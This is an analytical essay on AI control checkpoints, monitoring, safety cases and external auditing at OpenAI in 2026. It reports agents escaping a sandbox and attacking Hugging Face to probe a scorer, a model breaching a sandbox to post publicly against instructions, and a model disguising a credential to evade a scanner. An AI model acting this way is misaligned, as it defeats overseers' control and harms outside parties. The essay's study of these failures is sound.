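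He gives two reasons why it doesn't suit advanced AI. One is that tests of a finished system don't reliably show how it will behave in use. He cites a simulated evolution experiment in which the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from reproducing faster. Whenever one mutated, the program measured its reproduction rate in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there.

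Korzekwa's other reason is that an AI may do harm before anyone decides to release it. It might find a weakness in the software that contains it or manipulate someone who works on it, and he doubts that either would take great ability. Phishing emails fool people every day, and in 1988 the Morris worm, a program with no capacity for high-level decisions, reached an estimated 6,000 computers within 24 hours.

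He accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside others, and he offers no replacement for them. A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens may be a better comparison than a car factory, because its safety rules apply from the start of the work, whether or not anything is sold.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems during an internal test of its hacking ability, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's agents had escaped from their sandbox, and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board,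 although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The answers to Schmidt's two questions therefore differ, because OpenAI could stop its agents but didn't notice in time.

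OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. So $H$ was over 30 hours, which would have been ample if $D$ had been half an hour. But OpenAI built this version of the system after the attack, knowing what such an attack looked like, so the replay is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one.

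METR's findings about the agents' purpose are also somewhat tentative. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit did the investigation, with six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

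The attack supports Korzekwa's point about timing, because the harm came from an evaluation, a step meant to protect the public. It is much weaker evidence for his fear of catastrophe, since the agents attacked one company and OpenAI regained control of them. The agents were also far from superintelligent, so the attack doesn't test what Swoboda and colleagues say about the later checkpoints. It does show that a developer can miss a checkpoint with much weaker systems.

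California alleges in a lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number means little without knowing how serious the incidents were.

### Problems that appeared only in internal use

On the day OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, it also published its account of the long-horizon model, which was meant for long tasks and had faults that the pre-release tests missed. A few months earlier, this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős.

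In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the challenge's instructions asked for submissions on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up on submitting there when the sandbox blocked them. This one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and submitted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it.

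In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step might have looked acceptable on its own, so the new monitor examines the whole session and can pause it. The model had also written openly that it was bypassing the scanner, which made this case easier to detect.

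OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the monitor and the other new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It gives no rates, and it notes that a replayed session may not go wrong in the same way as the original. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm, partly because it happened to time out before it ran.

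When OpenAI published the account, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That statement covered one model in limited internal use, so the news about Hugging Face doesn't contradict it. The news does show how narrow such an assurance is, because those safeguards offered no protection against agents in a different part of the company's research.

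### Failed control or successful correction?

In both cases, OpenAI lost control of what its agents did. It corrected the long-horizon model before anything serious happened, because it had limited the model's use and was watching for trouble. In the Hugging Face case, it corrected the problem only after the harm, and another company made the attack public. Both cases led to better safeguards, but only the long-horizon case supports the checkpoints argument in the sense its defenders need.

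It is harder to say how much of the problem OpenAI fixed. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company credit for taking the long-horizon model out of use and publishing a candid report. But he doesn't accept monitoring as a lasting solution for a model that will break its instructions to finish a task. He argues that gradual deployment can work if it helps developers find the underlying fault, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch each new symptom.

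OpenAI found one underlying cause. Its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Forgetting might explain why the model broke a rule about where to post results, but it can't explain why the model disguised a credential to get past a scanner, since the model had described exactly what it was doing. GPT-6.1 Astra later showed the same tendency to overstep, so either the repairs hadn't removed it or later training had brought it back.

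Staff impressions are another source of warning at this stage, though they are not measurements. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that staff find some unreleased models harder to control. Testers' earlier unease about GPT-4o proved justified.

### Pausing the training itself

Developers had already accepted in their written policies that the danger can begin before release. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* described company policies that provided for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Some included commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability emerged before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. At the lower "High" level, it requires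 safeguards for deployment.

That threshold left a gap. On 7 August, almost four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company came to see its earlier safety assumptions as too weak.

OpenAI then slowed its own work, citing the attack and the early evidence about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Under new requirements described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. If the alert suggests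 a serious breach and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. $D + R$ should then be about an hour, provided that the monitor detects the problem at all. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's own account. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

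OpenAI responded far faster than it had in July, when it took more than a week. But the model had already reached the internet when the alert came, so the monitoring limited the escape rather than preventing it. Eighteen minutes is quick compared with an attack that takes 30 hours to prepare, but it would be too slow if the model needed only a few minutes to send out a stolen file.

These pauses are some evidence against Swoboda and colleagues, who argued from the companies' refusal to pause in 2023 that they wouldn't act responsibly when more was at stake. OpenAI stopped profitable work without waiting for its rivals. But it did so after incidents, for about two weeks at a time, and without any agreement that others would stop too. The pauses show that a company may stop work to fix a known fault, but they are weak evidence about whether companies would cooperate for months over a danger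 they disagreed about.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. The idea comes from industries where a failure can kill people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended it from deployment to training, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

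A very simple safety case for such a run might break the risk into three parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{escape} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{escape})$$

If each of the three probabilities is 10%, the total risk is 1 in 1,000. But the last one, the chance of evading the monitor, applies only to models that have already escaped the sandbox, and the skills needed to escape may also help a model evade the monitor. If escaped models evade it half the time, the total risk rises to 1 in 200. A developer that tested each safeguard separately, on ordinary models, would miss this increase.

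*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes OpenAI guidelines that cover all three parts. OpenAI wants developers to remove tasks that reward cheating and penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, which should make an escape attempt less likely. Developers should also use checkpoints from current training runs to attack their own sandboxes and find the gaps. Monitors should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it does harm, and records of agents' actions should be stored where nobody can alter them. Automated graders should have no access to a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI and Anthropic had each given them by accident. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set limits that would block a run.

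These precautions are sensible, but they don't amount to a safety case until someone shows that together they make the risk low enough. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from the records of thousands of identical valves, but no such record exists for a new model whose abilities may differ from those of every earlier one. The September guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not have governed staff use of the long-horizon model.

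OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI assumes that the model may not be aligned and relies mostly on containment and monitoring, with no live internet access during training. Once a model is in internal use, staff can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, so safety depends more on how the model behaves.

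OpenAI now tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. This is a tougher test than people alone would provide, unless the models deliberately underperform.

Monitoring now continues after release, in most external settings and in all internal use that involves tools. This gives a developer a chance to withdraw a bad model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor every copy or recall them, so the release decision is its last check on the model.

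### What outside assessors can see

All of these reviews leave a company judging its own work. On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations for a first phase:

| Organisation | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
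| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing checks missed | Samples of checkpoints, test and training transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
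| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks; selected models, tests and results, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The second and third claims give little assurance if the fourth is false, and the fourth most needs an outside check because OpenAI itself found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

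Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which include those that outsiders are least able to test. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

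Critics say this falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can choose whom the assessors interview and, in many cases, who joins their teams. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week there he asked colleagues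 why outside auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access, and that nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Evaluators with limited access can still find important faults. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this when they published a summary on 22 October, according to CNA's *External evaluators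 find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Only OpenAI received the full 61-page report.

The researchers could find that weakness because it was in the system they were there to examine. They would have been much less likely to find out if staff had ignored an alert or skipped a review. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four new assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.
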